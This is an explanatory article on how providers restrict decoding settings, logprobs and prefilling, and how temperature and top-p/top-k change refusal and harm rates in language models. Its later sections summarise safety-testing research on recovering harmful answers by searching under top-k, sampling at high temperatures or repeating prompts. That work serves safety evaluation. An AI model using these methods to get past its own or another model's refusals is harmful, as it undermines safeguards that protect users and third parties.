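# Provider control over decoding settings, log-probabilities and prefilling as a safety measure

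## How a model's output is drawn and who controls the draw

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, usually choosing each piece partly by chance. Decoding settings are the numbers that control the role of chance. Many customers don't run the model themselves but buy access from a company that runs it on its own computers. The customer's program sends requests and receives answers through an API (application programming interface). The company decides which decoding settings the customer may change, whether the customer may see the probabilities behind the text, and whether the customer may write the first words of the model's answer. These decisions can change how often a model produces harmful text, and some also change whether many copies of the same model fail together.

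### From scores to text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands long. Given the text so far (the prompt, any instructions from the company, whatever the model has already written), the model computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token on the list. Logits can be negative and add up to nothing in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

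pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ ( exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(zₙ / T) )

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, n is the size of the vocabulary and T is the temperature. Each logit is first divided by T. The exponential then makes every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes the values add up to one. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 does the opposite.

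*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, uses an invented example of a customer-support assistant handling a refund dispute. The assistant has four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a question, or deny the request. (Real tokens are usually shorter.) Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these logits are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. Dividing each by their sum, 19.125, gives probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%.

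To draw a token, the computer lays the four probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and takes the token whose stretch of the line contains it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) likens this to throwing a dart at pieces of different sizes. If the number is 0.70, it falls in the stretch for escalating the case, between 0.637 and 0.839, so the assistant escalates even though looking up the order was three times as likely.

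The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one. Because the draw repeats, even small probabilities matter. A token with a 1% chance at every step has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred steps, and every later score then depends on it. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible twenty-token sequences from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

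Almost all of this randomness comes from the decoder, the comparatively simple software that picks a token from the model's scores. The model itself computes the same scores every time, given the same input, parameters and arithmetic. Whoever runs the decoder can change how it picks tokens or stop it from picking at random.

### The settings, on one example

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls towards 0. The sampling formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at exactly 0, and software that accepts a temperature of 0 usually switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding.

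Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Setting k = 1 gives greedy decoding, where temperature has no effect, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes. Because k is fixed regardless of the probabilities, top-k includes nonsensical tokens when one token has nearly all the probability and excludes good ones when many continuations are reasonable, according to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods.

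Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest, so the number of tokens kept varies from step to step. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced the method. It can exclude more than one would expect, including reasonable words. In an example from *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), the older model GPT-2 gives the word "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name". With p at 0.95, top-p keeps only "is", so the model cannot produce "was", even though it would also fit.

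Logit bias lets the customer choose a token and a number, which the decoder adds to that token's logit before the draw. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's APIs, gives a range from −100 to 100. Values near −100 should ban the token, and values near 100 should force it.

The table shows these settings applied to the refund dispute. The temperature figures come from Hydari and Iqbal, and the other rows use the same logits at a temperature of 1.

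| Setting | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit bias of +3 on "deny" | 0.466 | 0.148 | 0.104 | 0.283 |

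Temperature never reorders or removes tokens. Doubling it from 1 to 2 makes a denial four times as likely, but a denial was already possible at 1. Top-p and top-k do remove tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* notes that developers almost always pair temperature with one of them, because a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable and the filter removes them. If the decoder applies temperature first, a top-p of 0.9 leaves three tokens in the example at temperature 1 but only two at temperature 0.5. Logit bias is the only setting in the table that can reorder the tokens, and a bias of +4 would put "deny" first.

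Computers usually take random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same stream. Hydari and Iqbal show how this affects a model's output using two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, both sampling at a temperature of 0.8 from the 50 most likely tokens. When the copies start from the same seed and run on matching software, they produce the same text, token for token.

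Hosted services offer weaker guarantees of repeatable output. OpenAI describes its seed setting as a best effort and has marked it as deprecated. Hydari and Iqbal, citing work at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, say one cause is that servers process several customers' requests in one batch. The size of the batch can change how the arithmetic rounds, and when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. Even greedy decoding can therefore give different answers to the same prompt.

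### Log-probabilities and prefilling

A log-probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token. A token with probability 1 has a logprob of 0, and less likely tokens have lower, negative logprobs. In the refund example, looking up the order has a logprob of −0.45 and denying the request has a logprob of −3.95. Logprobs are convenient because adding them gives the logprob of a whole passage, which avoids multiplying many small probabilities. On models that support the option, OpenAI returns the logprob of each token in the answer and, if the customer asks, those of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Reading logprobs does not change the draw, but it lets the customer see which other tokens were likely.

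Prefilling means supplying the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. A programmer who wants data in a particular format might supply the opening bracket to avoid a chatty introduction. Each draw depends on the text so far, and the calculation treats supplied tokens the same way as drawn ones. The customer therefore chooses the start of the answer and influences the rest, because the probabilities of later tokens depend on the prefill.

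### What hidden thinking changes

A reasoning model writes intermediate thinking before its answer. OpenAI says this thinking can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which it charges API customers for but does not show them. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a guide to its Claude models, also describes thinking that comes before the answer, and its sample response includes a summary of the thinking.

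A model draws its thinking tokens in the same loop as its answer tokens, though a company may add other machinery around the model, such as a program that compares several attempts and keeps one. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a reasoning trace, visible or hidden, is still a sequence of tokens, and that differences between traces may reflect only sampling over a longer chain. Temperature, top-p and top-k therefore affect the thinking as well as the answer. In a reply with 5,000 tokens of thinking and 200 of answer, 96% of the draws happen before the answer begins, and an unlikely token early on can change everything after it.

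### Hosted models and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and customers reach it only through an API. Customers can request a temperature, but the provider decides whether and how to apply it.

A provider can reject a user's decoding setting. Kimi, the model service of the Chinese company Moonshot, fixes the temperature of its K3 model at 1.0 and returns an error for any other value. A provider can also ignore the setting. According to *Thinking Mode*, a guide from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, setting the temperature in that mode causes no error and has no effect. DeepSeek gives compatibility with existing software as the reason. A third option is to accept a setting only within limits. The Chinese version of the guide says that the model deepseek-flash treats any top-p below 0.95 as 0.95 when it is thinking. Ignored settings are a particular problem for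 outside researchers, because someone who has not read the documentation could report results "at temperature 0" that were produced at a different temperature.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the learned numbers that make it up) and run it. Whoever runs the model also runs the decoder, so they control every setting above, including logprobs and prefilling, and the developer can only advise them.

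DeepSeek distributes its V4 models both through an API, under its terms of service, and as downloadable weights, under the permissive MIT licence. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a set of instructions for running the weights with the vLLM software, recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 1.0, but nothing enforces this. The page for AMD's version of the same model includes a sample request with a temperature of 0.5. DeepSeek's API would ignore that value in thinking mode, but this restriction is part of the service and doesn't apply when people run the weights themselves.

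Whether users can see a model's full thinking also depends on who serves the model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how people who serve gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, can return the full thinking to their users, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for now.

### Harm rate and correlation between copies

The harm rate is the probability that one sampled output in a given situation is harmful. It is one of two quantities that help to judge whether control over these settings makes anyone safer. Suppose people ask an assistant a thousand times whether they may mix two particular cleaning products, and five of the answers wrongly approve a dangerous mixture. The harm rate for that question is about 0.5%, but this figure holds only for the decoding settings that produced it. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a method for bounding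 such probabilities, states that the decoding strategy defines the distribution to which the bounds apply.

Correlation between copies is how much more often two copies both fail in the same situation than their average harm rate alone would predict. Suppose two pupils each get 5% of exam questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same question about 0.25% of the time. If both learned from a textbook with the same misprints, the figure may be close to 5%, even though each pupil still gets only 5% of questions wrong. Copies of a model share all their parameters, so they have much more in common than two pupils who share a textbook.

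The average harm rate and the rate at which two copies fail together can move in opposite directions, because a setting that removes scattered errors can also make every copy repeat the errors that remain. Suppose a model receives 100 equally common kinds of request, and each answer is a single draw. For 99 kinds, the harmful answer has a probability of 2%. For the last kind, the model has learned something wrong, and the probability is 60%. Under sampling, the average harm rate is 2.6%, and two copies given the same request both fail 0.4% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the likeliest answer, so it eliminates the harmful answers to the 99 kinds but gives the harmful answer to the last kind every time. The harm rate falls to 1%, but the joint failure rate rises from 0.4% to 1%, because whenever one copy fails, the other does too. If a thousand copies received the last kind of request,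 about 400 would give a harmless answer under sampling, and some of those might serve as a check on the rest.

Raising the temperature tends to have the opposite effects, making the copies less alike and unlikely harmful continuations more probable, even where a refusal is the most likely answer. Neither pattern always holds. If the model had learned something wrong about ten kinds of request instead of one, greedy decoding would have raised the harm rate too, from about 8% to 10%.

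## What the main providers allow and refuse

Users of older hosted models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could choose the temperature. By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot all served some models that did not allow this. When a customer requests a forbidden value, some providers return an error, and others return an answer without applying the setting.

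### OpenAI

OpenAI's restrictions began with its reasoning models. Developers who moved to GPT-5 in August 2025 found that the API rejected any temperature except the default of 1. A participant in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, pointed out that the company's earlier reasoning models behaved the same way. The restriction did not cover gpt-5-chat-latest, a version without reasoning. A user who tried its settings one by one reported in the same thread that it accepted temperature, top-p and logit bias but not logprobs.

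GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, added the value "none" to reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accept temperature, top-p and logprobs only at effort "none". At any other effort, a request that includes them returns an error. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano always return an error for these parameters because they don't offer "none". Their lowest effort is "minimal", according to a table that users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*.

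Customers therefore have to turn off the model's thinking if they want to control how tokens are sampled. For customers who leave it on, OpenAI suggests adjusting the effort, verbosity or maximum output length. These settings change how long the model thinks or writes, but not how the decoder picks a token from the model's scores, so they don't replace temperature.

A change of default can also break a request. GPT-5.2's default effort is "none", so a request that sets a temperature but no effort will work. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 24 April 2026, it made "medium" the default. A developer complained in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* that, as a result, GPT-5.5 rejects a temperature when no effort is specified, while GPT-5.4 accepts it.

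OpenAI does not provide logprobs for the original GPT-5 models, but it does for later GPT-5 models when reasoning effort is set to "none". Developers have disagreed about whether it removed logprobs from the whole family, but user tests in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* agree with the official rule. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all returned the logprob of each token in the answer.

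The confusion came partly from faults in the service. Three of those four models failed when the tester asked for the two or more most likely tokens at each position, and they returned error code 500, which indicates a server fault. A deliberate refusal normally returns code 400 or 403. The original GPT-5 models, for example, return 400 with a message that reasoning models do not support logprobs. Another user later got 20 alternatives per position from GPT-5.4 while GPT-5.4 mini still failed, and this difference also looks more like a bug than a policy.

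The GPT-6 family follows the same pattern, but its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, does not accept these settings at any reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists custom temperature, custom top-p and logprobs as unsupported on the model, which was released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove these settings whenever the effort is not "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both released on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October, offer "none", which implies that they accept the settings there. GPT-6 Astra does not offer it, and neither does GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out a week after GPT-6 Sol. The guide describes no way to prefill an answer on any of these models.

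### Anthropic

Anthropic was still giving customers more control at the start of 2025. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show that in January it extended prefilling to requests in which the model uses tools, such as a search function. In May it lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 on all models, but told customers how to change it back.

The first restriction came on 5 August 2025 with Claude Opus 4.1, which accepts a temperature or a top-p value but not both. Anthropic applied the same rule to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 that autumn and warned that requests with both would fail. Customers could still make the output more or less varied, but they could no longer use the common combination of a higher temperature and a top-p filter.

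Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 without prefilling, a contested decision. With Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it began returning an error for any temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default. It applied the same rule to Claude Opus 4.8 in May and Claude Sonnet 5 in June. Claude Fable 5, also released in June, does not accept prefilling.

Anthropic restricted its smaller models last. Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October 2026, can return an error if a request includes decoding settings or a prefilled reply, so software written for Haiku 4.5 may stop working. Some of the newest models also check whether the customer has edited earlier parts of the conversation.

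On 20 August 2026 Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and top-k from the message functions of its Python SDK, the library that many programmers use to call the API. The change was to the library, and the API still determines which values a model accepts. In November, Anthropic was still describing requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a non-default temperature, which implies that the model accepted them.

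Customers cannot stay on the more permissive models indefinitely. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after its launch, and scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November. Researchers can apply for continued access to some retired models, but other customers have to move to a newer model and accept its rules. Anthropic announced no logprob option for any Claude model in its release notes between October 2024 and November 2026.

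### Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, but at first customers could change it. AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, still had the temperature control when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released. In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a user quotes the note beside the control, which warns that lower values may affect reasoning.

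Two smaller Gemini models, 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore all three decoding settings, according to a blog post by Schmalbach, a software developer. Google's migration guide lists the settings as deprecated. Requests that include them are still valid, so a developer who switches to one of these models may not notice the change.

The Chinese services also differ from one another. Moonshot's Kimi K3 rejects temperatures it doesn't allow, while DeepSeek's thinking mode ignores the temperature a customer sets. The minimum top-p on deepseek-flash is above 0.5, so a customer who asks for 0.5 gets a much weaker filter than requested.

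### The rules side by side

Dates in the table are release dates, and a dash means that the rule is unconfirmed.

| Provider and model | Temperature | Logprobs | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano (August 2025) | Only 1; error otherwise | Error | – |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 (November and December 2025) | Adjustable at effort "none"; error otherwise | Available at effort "none"; error otherwise | – |
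| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra (September and October 2026) | Adjustable only at effort "none" | Available only at effort "none" | No option in the guide |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol (September 2026) | No custom value | Unavailable | No option in the guide |
| Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | Adjustable, but not together with top-p | No option announced | Available |
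| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | – | No option announced | Unavailable |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 (April to June 2026) | Only the default; error otherwise | No option announced | – |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | – | No option announced | Error |
| Anthropic: Claude Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) | Non-default values can return an error | No option announced | Can return an error |
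| Google: Gemini 3 (November 2025) | Adjustable; Google recommends 1.0 | – | – |
| Google: Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored | – | – |
| DeepSeek: thinking mode | Ignored | – | – |
| Moonshot: Kimi K3 | Only 1.0; error otherwise | – | – |

### Refusing a setting and ignoring it

Anthropic's API returns an error if a developer requests an answer from Claude Opus 4.7 at temperature 0. OpenRouter (2026), a company that sells access to many providers' models through one API, says that it silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for this model and that the same request succeeds.

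An error is more disruptive at first, because programs that depend on a non-default temperature break, but their owners find out immediately. AI Beat (2026), a blog, points out that many programs have a temperature written into their code, often 0 for repeatable output or 1.0 for variety. Anthropic's rule for Opus 4.7 covers only non-default values, and the API's default is 1, so a direct request at 1.0 should still work. The blog therefore goes a little too far in concluding that Opus 4.7 breaks all of these programs.

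Ignoring the setting keeps those programs running but removes a control their owners may rely on. One participant in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* works in healthcare and manages clinical risk by using temperature to limit how much answers vary. When GPT-5 rejected the setting, that developer could look for another safeguard. If the service had ignored it instead, the answers would have started to vary without warning.

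The handling of temperature settings can differ even within one reseller. APIYI sells GPT-6 Astra through several routes. Its official routes return an error when a customer sets a temperature, while another accepts the value and ignores it. Software between the customer and the provider can also cause requests to fail. Older versions of LiteLLM, a program that gives developers one interface to many providers, identified OpenAI's reasoning models by names beginning with "gpt-5". They therefore passed the temperature on to GPT-6 Astra unchanged, and OpenAI rejected the requests.

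So a successful request does not prove that the service applied the setting. A participant in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* suggested that OpenAI itself might accept temperature and top-p for newer GPT-5 models and then ignore them. The thread does not settle whether this happens.

Repeating a prompt is a rough way to test whether a service applies the requested temperature. Suppose a model, asked to reply with one word, gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. At temperature 0, it should give the first answer nearly every time. At temperature 1, ten answers would all match only about 0.6% of the time. A mixture of answers to requests made at temperature 0 therefore strongly suggests that the service ignored the setting.

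### The reasons that providers give

Google gives the clearest explanation for leaving temperature at its default. It says that Gemini 3's reasoning works best at that setting, and that values below 1.0 may cause looping or worse results, particularly on hard mathematical and reasoning tasks. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* gives business customers the same reason. Google gave this explanation when it was recommending the default and customers could still change the setting.

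The warning about loops is plausible. Suppose a model is repeating a line of thought and, at temperature 1, has a 10% chance of moving on after each repetition. It then has about a 90% chance of escaping within 22 repetitions. If moving on and repeating are the only two options, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of moving on to about 1.2% each time, and the chance of escaping within 22 repetitions to about 24%. With greedy decoding, the model would never escape unless the probabilities changed. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, so it has many opportunities to get stuck.

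Not everyone finds the default better. The user who quoted the AI Studio note says that Gemini 3.1 Pro kept making unrequested changes to code at 1.0, including removing parts of the program's logic. This is one person's experience, but the failure is of a different kind from the one Google describes. A setting that helps a model finish a difficult proof could still make it less predictable when editing files.

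Anthropic gives no reason in its release notes for refusing decoding settings. The closest it comes is saying that the lower top-p default in May 2025 would improve answers and reduce errors in tool use. AI Beat says the company believed these settings were a poor way to control a model's behaviour and that prompting is more reliable. This is the blog's interpretation, because in the sentence it quotes from the migration guide, Anthropic only tells developers to leave the settings out and use prompts instead.

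Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes effort as the control for thinking depth, speed and cost. Customers cannot turn thinking off on that model. Anthropic doesn't say there that effort replaced temperature, and the two settings control different things.

OpenAI's changelog and its guides to GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 give no reason either. Forum users have guessed that a fixed temperature keeps the reasoning stable, or that the model adjusts something internally. OpenAI might restrict logprobs for a separate reason, since competitors could use them for distillation (training one model on another's outputs), but it does not mention this in these documents. DeepSeek cites compatibility with existing software, which explains why its API returns no error but not why the temperature is fixed.

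None of these stated reasons mentions safety, though OpenAI and Anthropic discuss it elsewhere in the same documents. In its entry for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announces monitoring for misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers or users intended) and lists it separately from the missing decoding settings. Anthropic announces classifiers that screen requests to Claude Fable 5 and its answers. Neither company connects these safeguards with its rules on temperature, and their reasons for those rules remain unknown.

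## How temperature and truncation change the rate of harmful outputs

Fixing the temperature can change how often a model produces harmful text, even if the provider fixes it for another reason. For a single choice between two tokens, the change is simple to calculate. Experiments on complete answers mostly find smaller effects, and not all in the same direction.

### One choice between refusing and complying

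Suppose someone makes a harmful request and the model's first token settles the outcome. One token begins a refusal and the other begins a harmful answer. Call their logits r and c. The softmax formula gives both probabilities the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one by the other:

odds of refusing at T = exp(r / T) ÷ exp(c / T) = exp(r − c)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the odds of refusing are exp(r − c). At any other temperature T, the odds are that value raised to the power 1/T.

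If the model has a 1% chance of complying at temperature 1, the odds of refusing are 99 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares those odds to 9,801 to 1, which lowers the chance of complying to 0.01%. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the original odds, giving about 10 to 1, which raises the chance of complying to 9.1%. Under greedy decoding, the model never complies.

Lowering the temperature raises the rate of harmful outputs when the harmful answer is the more likely one. If the model has a 60% chance of complying with a harmful request at temperature 1, the chance rises to 69% at 0.5 and to 100% under greedy decoding.

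| Chance of complying at T = 1 | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.0001% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 0 | 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 0 | 1.2% | 25% |
| 40% | 0 | 31% | 45% |
| 60% | 100% | 69% | 55% |

Low temperatures remove rare failures and make likely ones certain, while high temperatures push the failure rate in every row towards 50%. As in the earlier example with 100 kinds of request, whether a lower temperature makes a model safer overall depends on how likely it is to fail on each kind.

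Real vocabularies have far more than two tokens, which can make high temperatures riskier than they appear in the table. Suppose the refusal token still has 99%, but 100 other tokens share the last 1% equally. At a temperature of 2, the chance of starting with one of those tokens is about 50%, compared with 9.1% when a single token has the whole 1%. Many of them would begin nonsense or a refusal in different words, so sampling one does not always lead to a harmful answer.

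### What top-p and top-k do to the unlikely branch

Top-p sampling can remove a rare failure completely. If p is 0.95 and the refusal token has a 99% probability, that token alone meets the threshold, so the decoder discards the 1% alternative and the model always refuses. A 10% alternative would remain, because the refusal token's 90% falls short of the threshold.

Raising the temperature can restore a branch that top-p would otherwise remove. If the decoder applies temperature before top-p, the 1% branch rises above 5% once the temperature exceeds about 1.56, and a top-p of 0.95 then keeps it. Top-k with k of at least 2 keeps the branch at every temperature.

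In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) compared top-p and top-k filtering on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. For each of 128 harmful requests, their program searched the model's possible continuations for a harmful answer. Under the model's default settings, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, the search found one for about 24% of the requests. With top-k, it found one for more than 90%, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. They attribute the gap to top-k keeping a fixed number of tokens, which leaves alternatives to refusal even when the model gives refusal a high probability.

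These percentages count the requests for which the search found a harmful answer at least one ten-thousandth as likely as a typical answer of the same length. They don't measure how often the model gives harmful answers, because any particular long answer is very improbable. Top-k can also keep a harmful answer possible but rare. If the refusal token has 99.9% of the probability and k is 20, the other 19 tokens share at most about 0.1%. The figure for the default settings is a minimum, because the search ran out of time on about 70% of the requests. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found harmful answers for 11.7% of requests.

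Training can narrow the gap between the filters. For a model trained to resist attacks on its internal computations, the search found no harmful answers under the default settings, and with k set to 5 it found them for only 2.3% of requests.

### Why whole answers are less tidy

The odds formula holds for two tokens at one step, but not for two complete answers. Karan and Du (2025) prove this in *Reasoning with Sampling* and call the contrary view a common misconception. Raising the probability of each complete answer to a power would account for everything that follows the first token. Temperature works one token at a time, so the first draw depends only on the probabilities of the possible first tokens, not on how each token's probability divides among the answers that follow it.

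*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) illustrates this with answers of two tokens, each either "a" or "b". The first token is "a" 60% of the time. After "a", the second token is "a" 90% of the time, but after "b" the two options are equally likely. The answer "aa" therefore has a probability of 54% and "ba" has 20%, a ratio of 2.7. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula would square that ratio and make "aa" 7.3 times as likely as "ba", but sampling token by token makes it only 4.4 times as likely. Answers beginning with "b" get 30.8% of the total probability when sampled this way, compared with 21.3% if the formula applied to complete answers. If those were the harmful answers, applying the formula to complete answers would underestimate the harm rate by almost a third.

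Lowering the temperature can also make compliance more likely when a model's refusals are split among several wordings. Suppose a model can refuse with any of three openings, each with a probability of 20%, and can comply with only one, which has a probability of 40%. Refusal is more likely overall, but greedy decoding always picks the complying opening. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of complying from 40% to 57%.

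A long answer can also give the model several opportunities to abandon a refusal. With ten opportunities at 1% each, the probability that it does so at least once is 9.6% at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the probability per opportunity rises to 9.1% and the total to about 62%. Applying the odds formula directly to the 9.6% would underestimate the total at 25%.

In practice, refusals are more uniform and more stable than these examples suggest. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that 87 of 91 greedy refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, began with the same few words. At a temperature of 2, 43% of the model's answers to requests it had refused differed from the greedy opening within four tokens, but about 93% of its answers to such requests from the same benchmark (a standard set of test prompts) were still refusals.

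One likely reason is that the refusal is largely determined before the model samples the first token. In all seven models that Howard and colleagues tested, a simple classifier that read the model's activations at the end of the prompt predicted almost perfectly whether the greedy answer would be a refusal. Changing the first few words therefore often changes only how the model refuses.

### Experiments between 0 and 1

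In *The Instability of Safety* (December 2025, revised October 2026), Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) and no top-p or top-k truncation. A separate model, the judge, labeled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

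The label differed between seeds on 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0, depending on the model, and on 13% to 24% at temperature 1. The increase was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.1% to 23.6%. The rate for Qwen 3 8B was already 17.6% at temperature 0.3 and changed little above that.

Across all 20 settings, the label changed at least once for an average of 24.9% of requests. Many of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance, so a changed label does not necessarily mean the model gave a harmful answer. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average fell to 11.4%.

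Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the models may have produced less coherent text at that setting and failed to engage with the request. Another possible explanation, based on the odds formula, is that requests a model usually grants under greedy decoding get some refusals at temperature 1, so labels can change more often while compliance falls.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found the opposite trend in Gemma-3N-E4B, a small open-weight model from Google. Over 100 runs of each request at each temperature, the model failed 5.5% of the time at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.

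Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 removed a little over a quarter of the failures. It would have removed nearly all of them if the model usually refused these requests and failed only on rare samples. Most of the failures at temperature 0 are probably on requests where a failure is the model's most likely response.

Broadwater found the same concentration of failures in a second test, which gave about 225 prompts to four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. With three answers per prompt at temperature 0, about 82% of model-prompt pairs produced no failures. A small group of pairs, some of which failed all three times, accounted for most of the failures. When Broadwater drew more answers per prompt, failure rates in this test also rose with temperature.

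Other comparisons found little or no effect. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of requests that models should refuse, tested six models at temperatures 0 and 0.7. Their refusal rates were nearly the same at both.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) used 440 of the benchmark's requests to test models after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on harmless general instructions, repeating each run with five random seeds. The Llama models always granted more harmful requests on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no discernible difference.

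Even for Llama, the results from the five seeds overlapped so much that someone who trained only one model might have reached a different conclusion. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed moved the share of harmful requests the model granted from 73% to 82%.

### Refusals at higher temperatures

Refusals weaken more clearly above a temperature of 1. Howard and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks. About half the prompts were harmful requests and the rest were harmless. The models produced no reasoning before their answers.

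The researchers recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then drew ten answers to every prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. At a temperature of 2, the models still refused 91.9% of the time on average. The lowest rate was 84%, for Qwen3.8-27B on one of the benchmarks. That model refused the same prompts 94.5% of the time at temperature 1 and 92.8% at 1.5, so most of the drop from greedy decoding came between 1.5 and 2.

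Losing 8% of refusals matters more when a user can repeat the prompt. The table covers prompts refused under greedy decoding and gives the share that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
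| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Not all of these answers were harmful, because models also refuse some harmless requests, and answering those is an improvement. The table therefore measures how stable refusals are, and the rate of harmful outputs would be lower than the rates it shows.

High temperatures rarely made harmless answers harmful. When the greedy answer was neither a refusal nor harmful, between 0.7% and 1.4% of the answers at a temperature of 2 were harmful, depending on the model. At these rates, a service with a million such requests a day would still produce 7,000 to 14,000 harmful answers daily.

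### Why the results disagree

The studies treat incoherent text differently, so the same text can make a model look more dangerous in one study and safer in another. In a pilot by Howard and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B with its usual top-p of 0.9 produced garbled or repetitive text in 70.5% of answers at a temperature of 1.5 and in nearly all of them at 2. The researchers switched to another filter for that model and counted incoherent answers separately from both preserved refusals and coherent answers. Broadwater's second test includes incoherent responses among the failures. In Larsen's study, a garbled answer that doesn't help with the request lowers the compliance rate.

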